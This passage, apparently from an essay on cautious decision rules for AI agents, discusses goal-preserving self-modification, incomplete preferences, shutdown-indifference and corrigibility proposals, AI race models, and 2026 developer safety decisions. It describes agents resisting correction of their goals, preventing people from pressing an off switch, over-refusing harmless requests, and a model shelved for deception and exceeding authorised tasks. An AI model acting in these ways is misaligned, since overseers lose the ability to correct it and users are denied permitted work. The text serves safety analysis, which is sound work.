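| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have later | Either policy | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Doesn't mind rewrites, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have after the rewrite | Makes only harmless changes |

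Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent does so at once, while a realistic agent leaves the function alone because it foresees that the change would make it play worse chess, which is bad by its current standard. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts will perform just as well by that function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

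The theorem is about agents that maximise expected utility, but the same reasoning applies to a single decision under maximin. A maximin forest agent would refuse to switch to the expected-value rule, because it would then plant and might damage the soil. An expected-value agent would also refuse to switch to maximin, because it would then do nothing. Since an agent with either rule would keep it, an agent's choice to keep its rule is no evidence that the rule is good.

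The cautious rule is less secure if a different part of the agent controls changes to its code. Suppose the designers use maximin to choose the agent's actions in the forest but let an ordinary expected-value planner manage software upgrades. Deleting maximin is then an improvement by the planner's measure.

An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If learning would change its utility function, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A maximin agent whose list of possible readings of its goal leaves out songbirds could likewise resist an owner who tried to add them, if switching to the new list would lower its worst-case value under the old list.

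### Two offers that are better together

An agent can sometimes improve on a cautious rule by that rule's own standard. Suppose "forest health" has only two readings, biomass and diversity, and the default scores 0 under both. The agent will receive two offers in turn, to thin the north side of the forest (North) and to replant the south side (South).

| Plan | Biomass | Diversity | Lowest score |
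|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept North only | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Accept South only | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Accept both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the veto rule, the agent refuses each offer because it would lose a point under one reading. The agent ends up with nothing, although accepting both offers would have gained 4 points under each reading.

Foresight alone may not solve this. Suppose the agent treats whatever it already has as its new default. Once it has accepted North, the veto rule requires it to refuse South, because South would lower its biomass score from 5 to 4. This leaves it with −1 for diversity, so an agent that foresees this will refuse North too. But if the agent can first rewrite its rule so that it will accept both offers, the veto rule allows the rewrite, because accepting both scores 4 under each reading and refusing both scores 0. A maximin agent that adds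 up the scores for its whole plan doesn't need to rewrite its rule, because after it accepts North, accepting South raises its lowest total from −1 to 4.

The rewritten agent behaves as if biomass had a weight between one-sixth and five-sixths, whatever its actual credence, so it isn't necessarily an expected-value agent. With a credence of 0.95 in biomass, an expected-value agent would accept North but refuse South, because South's expected value would be −0.70.

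### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make a general argument from this kind of pressure in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had previously argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could act like a committee in which every member has a veto, and still avoid following a strategy that was worse than some alternative. Nate Soares persuaded him that this was wrong.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and must agree on the topping. These are their utilities:

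| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David receive a few offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

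Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then rank the toppings in a single order, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This can be a bad deal for David if there are many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. When John and David sign, they use random numbers to choose which vetoes to give up, with the probabilities set so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same. The only overall effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both prefer.

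To see the size of the gain, suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. The first four rows give the chances, out of 64, of ending with each topping.

| | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his, and David does with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
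| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| David's average utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's average utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

Here even the simple contract helps both of them, but nearly all of the gain goes to John. The lottery splits it equally.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some option B to A but doesn't rank a third option, C, against either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, with anchovy as C. No utility function can represent such preferences by treating unranked options as equal, because anchovy would then equal both mushroom and pepperoni, making those two equal even though the agent prefers one to the other.

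They argue that if preferences are strongly incomplete, a lottery like John and David's can move some probability from a worse option to a better one, so the agent gains by filling in its missing rankings. Otherwise, the agent can group the options it doesn't rank against each other and then rank the groups, which gives it a utility function. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to commit or rewrite itself until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

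They present this as a sketch and concede several gaps:

- **Foresight.** John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell think this is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance.
- **Stepping stones.** A pair that thinks ahead might accept a topping neither wants because someone else will swap it for sausage. The argument would then have to use each topping's value for future trades.
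- **Change over time.** Those trading values shift as offers run out or new information arrives, so the contract has to set out a whole policy and not just a fixed ranking.
- **Different beliefs.** If John and David disagree about which offers are coming, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, though bets or insurance might help.
- **Several gaps at once.** When many rankings are missing, the parties must still agree on how to fill them, and their bargaining could break down.

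Disagreement about offers is less of a problem for an agent with several readings of one goal, since it can apply the same model of the world to every reading. But it still needs something like Nash bargaining to decide how to share the gains among those readings.

Wentworth and Lorell also note that most economists think real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If so, a third party could in principle profit by arranging the missing contracts, which Wentworth and Lorell see as a business opportunity. The contracts could also be missing because they are hard to arrange, although an agent that can edit its own code should find them easier to arrange than a market does.

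### Why the forest agent stays where it is

This argument wouldn't get the original forest agent to plant. None of its three actions is better than another under all three readings, so its preferences aren't strongly incomplete. A utility function that gives Nothing, Thin and Plant the same number represents those preferences. No lottery over the actions would change this, because any chance of thinning or planting lowers the soil score below zero.

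Adding Fence, which scores 1 under every reading, does make the preferences strongly incomplete, because Fence beats Nothing but neither Fence nor Nothing is ranked against Plant. If the options became available one at a time, the agent might gain by accepting Plant as a step towards Fence. But the contract would get the agent to Fence more often. The average score under the soil reading would never be lower than before, so that reading would still be protected. An agent that could choose from all four actions at once would pick Fence without a contract.

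### Agents that plan ahead

This dispute matters for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to build agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they have no reason to spend resources on controlling their off switch. The proposal may not work if capable agents always fill in their missing preferences.

Thornley replies that the argument assumes a short-sighted form of the veto rule, in which the agent considers one swap at a time and keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer. An agent can lack a preference between two options without following that rule. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports this reply with a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a certain loss and it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain when it could do otherwise.

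Petersen's rule builds on one by the philosopher Richard Bradley, whose *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) argues that rational preferences need only be free of cycles that contain a strict preference, so they can be incomplete or even intransitive. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option that is worse than some other, and then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen extends this to sequences of choices by having the agent consider whole plans and never follow one that was worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier.

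Without inertia, the forest agent could switch from Plant to Thin and then to careless planting. Petersen's agent may also switch from Plant to Thin, but it then refuses careless planting because it could have had Plant, which is better under every reading. In the two-offer case, the agent won't refuse both offers, even without a commitment, because accepting both is better than refusing both under each reading.

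Petersen proves that such an agent is invulnerable in any finite sequence of choices, even when it is uncertain what will happen, provided it works backwards from the possible endings. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows a weakness in a particular way of choosing, not in incomplete preferences themselves.

However, Petersen's rule offers less protection than the veto rule. Nothing, Thin and Plant are all permissible, because none is worse than another under every reading, so the forest agent is no longer paralysed. But Plantation, the single-species scheme, is also permissible, because it has the highest biomass score. Plantation was excluded before because the veto rule favours the default, which Petersen's rule does not.

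### Whether behaviour locks in anyway

An invulnerable agent could still lose the gaps in its preferences in practice, because each choice narrows what it may do next. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. When the agent knows what choices are coming, or has beliefs about them, it picks a whole plan at the start and carries it out. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

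Petersen gives formal results for agents that discover choices they had never imagined. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If they lead to new outcomes, some trammelling occurs, but the agent always keeps a minimum number of options it may choose freely between. This minimum is the number of groups the outcomes fall into when the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same group but cannot rank outcomes from different groups against each other.

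That count doesn't apply to rival readings of a goal, because their outcomes don't usually fall into such groups. Two schemes that score 4, 1, 1 and 1, 4, 1 both beat Nothing under every reading, but they can't be ranked against each other. Petersen acknowledges that the argument about known choices is conceptual, without a formal proof, and that the results for unforeseen choices leave out chance events.

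In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the rule moves all the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan when it is switched on, and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. For the shutdown problem, this could mean picking a plan in which nobody presses the button and then preventing people from pressing it. Wentworth cares about what the agent does, not which other plans it would have found acceptable at the start.

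Petersen answers that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks one of two unranked options may pick the other the next time it faces the same choice. Petersen adds that Thornley's proposal includes other requirements, besides the rule for incomplete preferences, that govern how the agent treats its off switch.

How much lock-in matters depends on what purpose the gaps in the agent's preferences serve. If the forest agent settles on thinning and the owner returns halfway through to say they meant diversity, the agent needs to be following a plan that allows for correction. Petersen's rule permits such plans, but it also permits plans to thin the forest whatever the owner says.

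### When new information reverses a plan

A worst-case agent can want to bind itself even if it will face only one decision. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent is offered North or South. Before the toss, the agent plans to accept whichever offer comes. Under each reading, this plan gains 5 points half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average gain of 2, so both maximin and the veto rule approve it. After the toss, the available offer scores −1 under one of the readings, so both rules reject it and the agent abandons its plan, even though it has learned nothing about what the owner meant.

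Such an agent would give up almost 2 points to commit itself before the toss. It would also give up almost 2 points to accept the offer in a sealed envelope, because it knows it will refuse if it looks inside. An expected-value agent never has a reason to give up points to avoid information about the world.

The coin toss also shows why the argument for stability doesn't extend to every worst-case agent. When an agent maximizes expected utility, the rest of its best plan remains best by that standard as events unfold, and Everitt and colleagues' proof relies on this property. Maximin lacks it, so a maximin agent's present rule can give it a reason to make sure it won't follow that rule later.

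Economists have run into the same difficulty with agents that use a set of probability distributions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) describes Kate, who is saving for retirement and asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay the same or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The experts had given this news probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Kate could update all three forecasts, or keep only the one that gave the news the highest probability. Kovach proposes a compromise: she drops any forecast that gave the news too low a probability compared with the best one.

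In the coin-toss case, the agent still reverses its plan under all three methods. Each result of the toss has a probability of one half under both readings, so the agent has no grounds for dropping either one.

Kovach credits Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider with a condition, called rectangularity, under which a worst-case agent sticks to its plans. Roughly, the agent's set of probability distributions must include every combination of a belief about what it will learn with the beliefs it might hold afterwards. In the coin-toss case, the set must include the belief that the coin always brings the offer that is harmful under the owner's true goal. Accepting the offer scores −1 under that belief, so the agent refuses both before and after the toss. Its choices are now consistent, but it gives up an average of 2 points under each reading because its set includes an implausible belief about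 the coin.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff took the opposite approach and let the agent's updated beliefs depend on its earlier choices and options, so an agent that had planned to accept the offer would still want to accept it after the toss. Infra-Bayesian updating has a similar effect.

A simpler remedy for an agent that can rewrite itself is to apply maximin once, to complete plans, and then turn itself into an agent that carries out the winning plan. This preserves the worst-case guarantee it had at the start. If it can randomise and its scores are limited, the winning plan is also the best one under a "least favourable" set of fixed weights on the readings, so the agent will then act like an expected-value agent with those weights. Becoming consistent in this way doesn't necessarily make a cautious agent bolder. The rewritten agent accepts the offer in the coin-toss case, but it still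 does nothing in the original forest example, where the weights give soil at least five-sixths.

### Ranking corrigibility above the task

Designers could instead give an agent complete preferences that put caution first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes this for corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts shutdown and correction. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

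1. Deference: it proposes an action and waits for approval.
2. Switch access: it keeps its off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: it says nothing false.
4. Low impact: it preserves its ability to pursue other goals, as in attainable utility preservation.
5. Task reward, which has an upper and lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can never outweigh a higher one. For a task whose scores lie between −10 and 10, and an impact score that is either 0 or −1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which loses 86 points. The agent could gain at most 85 points from all the other scores together.

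Because the sum ranks every pair of options, Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives this agent no reason to change. The ranking also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because the agent waits for approval even when it has nothing left to learn from the answer. But it will wait no matter how valuable the task is, so an owner who never replies can paralyse it. The impact score can also block useful work. If planting a forest adds anything to that score, no amount of task reward can make up for it.

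Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. A second theorem applies over many rounds to an agent whose learned scores and planning are imperfect. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent will ever act without approval, lie or have an excessive impact.

The limit becomes weak over long periods. One of its factors is the sum of γ^(−t) over all rounds t, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.3, this factor is about 72,600 after ten rounds, so the agent's errors must be tiny for the limit to be useful. Larger weights are enough to meet the theorem's conditions only if γ is below a threshold of at most one-third, which makes the agent care very little about the future. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the size of the rewards.

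The many-round theorem also covers agents that create successors, but it assumes the most important part, because Nayebi defines creating a successor so that the new agent inherits all five scores. The theorem therefore shows that successors with these values will probably behave well, but not that an agent free to write any successor would choose to pass the values on. The main safeguard against a bad successor is that the agent must propose creating one, as with any other action, and wait for a person to approve it.

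That person may find it hard to check what they are approving. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed is impossible.

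Checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps is easier, because a checker can simulate the agent many times. But the procedure in Nayebi's proof passes an agent if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one in four, so it would usually pass an agent that misbehaved in a tenth of the simulations. It also can't detect an agent that misbehaves only after the steps it simulates.

The impossibility result doesn't rule out proofs about particular successors. Everitt and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. A cautious agent could similarly require proof that a successor would keep the cautious rule. It would then keep its present code, including any mistakes, whenever it couldn't find a proof.

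## Whether competition pushes developers to drop cautious rules

A developer can remove an agent's cautious rule in the next version, even if the agent would keep it. Competition may give the developer a reason to do so, since a company whose forest-management agent does nothing may lose customers to companies whose agents plant trees.

### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

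Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at complete precaution if that figure is above 1. With two teams and with µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5. The table applies the model to this case.

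| Precautions of teams A and B | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 and 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.83 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 43% |

Both teams would be better off if both took complete precautions. But if A does so, B gains by cutting its own precautions to 0.82. A then does best by cutting to about 0.70, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5. In the last row, only A becomes more careful. The chance of disaster falls, but A loses about a quarter of its expected utility.

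More competitors make the race more dangerous. Five teams would each choose a precaution level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster would be 80%. Less enmity makes it safer, and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take complete precautions. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. If the two teams in the table knew their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%. A team has more reason to skimp on precautions if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind.

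The model assumes a single race in which only the winner's precautions matter and every precaution slows a team down. Companies that sell competing products usually lose customers more gradually than they would in such a race, and some precautions make a product better. The safety filters tested on a simulated car did not reduce its reward, so a rival would have gained nothing by removing them.

### Selection among agents

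Teams in the race model choose their precautions deliberately, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that cautious agents could disappear without anyone planning it. He reasons that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because companies will copy the designs that succeed and abandon those that don't, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

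Part of his argument applies directly to cautious rules. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help it reach its goal. Similarly, the veto rule removes an agent's option to plant the forest.

A small advantage can be enough for a design to spread widely. If use of one design grows 10% faster per generation than use of all the others, its share rises from 1% to half in about 48 generations. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be far shorter than human ones.

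However, whether having more options is an advantage depends on what buyers and regulators favor. If customers avoid agents that break the law, or courts fine the companies that sell them, the more restricted agent may spread faster. Hendrycks himself proposes countering selection with institutions that encourage cooperation and with constraints on agents.

The evidence below is about company safety policies and the behaviour of AI products. It doesn't involve agents choosing among interpretations of a goal, so it applies to maximin, the veto rule and deference only by analogy.

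### Weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey.

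The grades are the reviewers' judgements, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share the concerns of the institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because readers can confirm much of it in the companies' own documents.

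Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer dropping a cautious rule because of competition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, says Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors paused too.

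The race model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. If team A, with precautions of 0.83, dropped out and team B stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would go back up from 43% to 50%. But without a rival, B would have no reason to skimp on precautions. With many competitors, one departure makes less difference. If one of five teams left, the others would raise their precautions only from 0.2 to 0.25.

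OpenAI made its own safeguards partly conditional in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to do the following:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
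- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause permits weaker safeguards but isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any. Two companies with this clause couldn't push each other to keep weakening their safeguards, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. A third company with almost no safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs towards its level, and the main obstacle would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

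These documents show that competition now influences what companies are willing to promise. They are weaker evidence about what companies do, and a company may cite competition to justify a change it wanted anyway. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Refusing harmless requests

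Users notice caution most directly when a model refuses a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Models that rejected toxic prompts more often also tended to reject harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. The developer of a model that often rejects both could please users by making it less careful.

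Better techniques can reduce the trade-off between caution and usefulness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting dangerous information, mainly about weapons. An early version blocked attacks well but refused too many harmless requests. A later one raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, although it needed 23.7% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that reduced the refusal rate to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, someone who made 20 requests a day would encounter one about every 100 days.

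In this case, the developer could keep the safeguard and make it more accurate because most of the early refusals were errors. The forest agent's refusal to plant isn't an error under the veto rule, so greater accuracy wouldn't prevent it.

### Delays and lost capability in 2026

Three decisions in the autumn of 2026 are evidence that competition does not always push developers to drop cautious rules. The AI Safety Index was published too early to cover them.

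In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a competitive market, but customers dislike agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, so shelving the model may also have served its commercial interests.

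In October, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot accepted this measured loss of capability for safety, though few ordinary customers would notice it.

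Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is the most direct test, because it came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

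The delay may have a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even twice that would be less than a week.

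Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if the practice continued throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

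These decisions show that developers sometimes choose more caution than their published commitments require. Anthropic had no obligation to delay pretraining, so it could also cancel a similar delay next time. Small delays are easier for a company to accept, so these decisions don't show that it would accept a large one.

### Coordination, liability and customer demand

In the race model, an enforceable agreement to take complete precautions would double both teams' expected utility and remove the risk of disaster. Developers took several steps towards coordination in 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices in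 September. But the accord is voluntary, so signatories still have the same incentive to cut their precautions.

Governments can also impose caution directly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Amodei wants legislation that would apply to all frontier companies. Lifland argues that national rules would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

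Coordination requires some way to check what companies are doing. In the race model, teams that learn how close their rivals are may take more risks, so inspectors could report on a company's precautions without publishing details of its progress.

Liability makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it. Suppose the winner in the two-team race had to pay a penalty L after a disaster, measured in the same units as the value of success. Each team would then choose precautions of 0.5 + L/(1 + L), up to the maximum of 1. A penalty of 0.25 would raise precautions from 0.5 to 0.7, and a penalty of 1 would raise them to the maximum. But this works only if the company would survive the disaster and be able to pay.

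Courts are already considering smaller harms. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Such cases encourage caution but could encourage too much, because the owner of a damaged forest has an obvious complaint against the developer, while an owner whose forest could have been healthier may never know it.

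Amodei argues that demand can also make companies more careful. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei heads Anthropic, which benefits from this argument, and he agrees that competition also creates a race to the bottom.

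The effect of competition on a cautious rule depends on how much value the rule loses for customers. If forest owners' intentions matched the agent's credences, 98% of owners would be better off with an agent that plants than with one that does nothing, so competition would probably eliminate maximin and the veto rule in this market. But it would favour an agent that asks which reading its owner meant, as long as the burden of asking is less than the 1.98 points the answer is worth.
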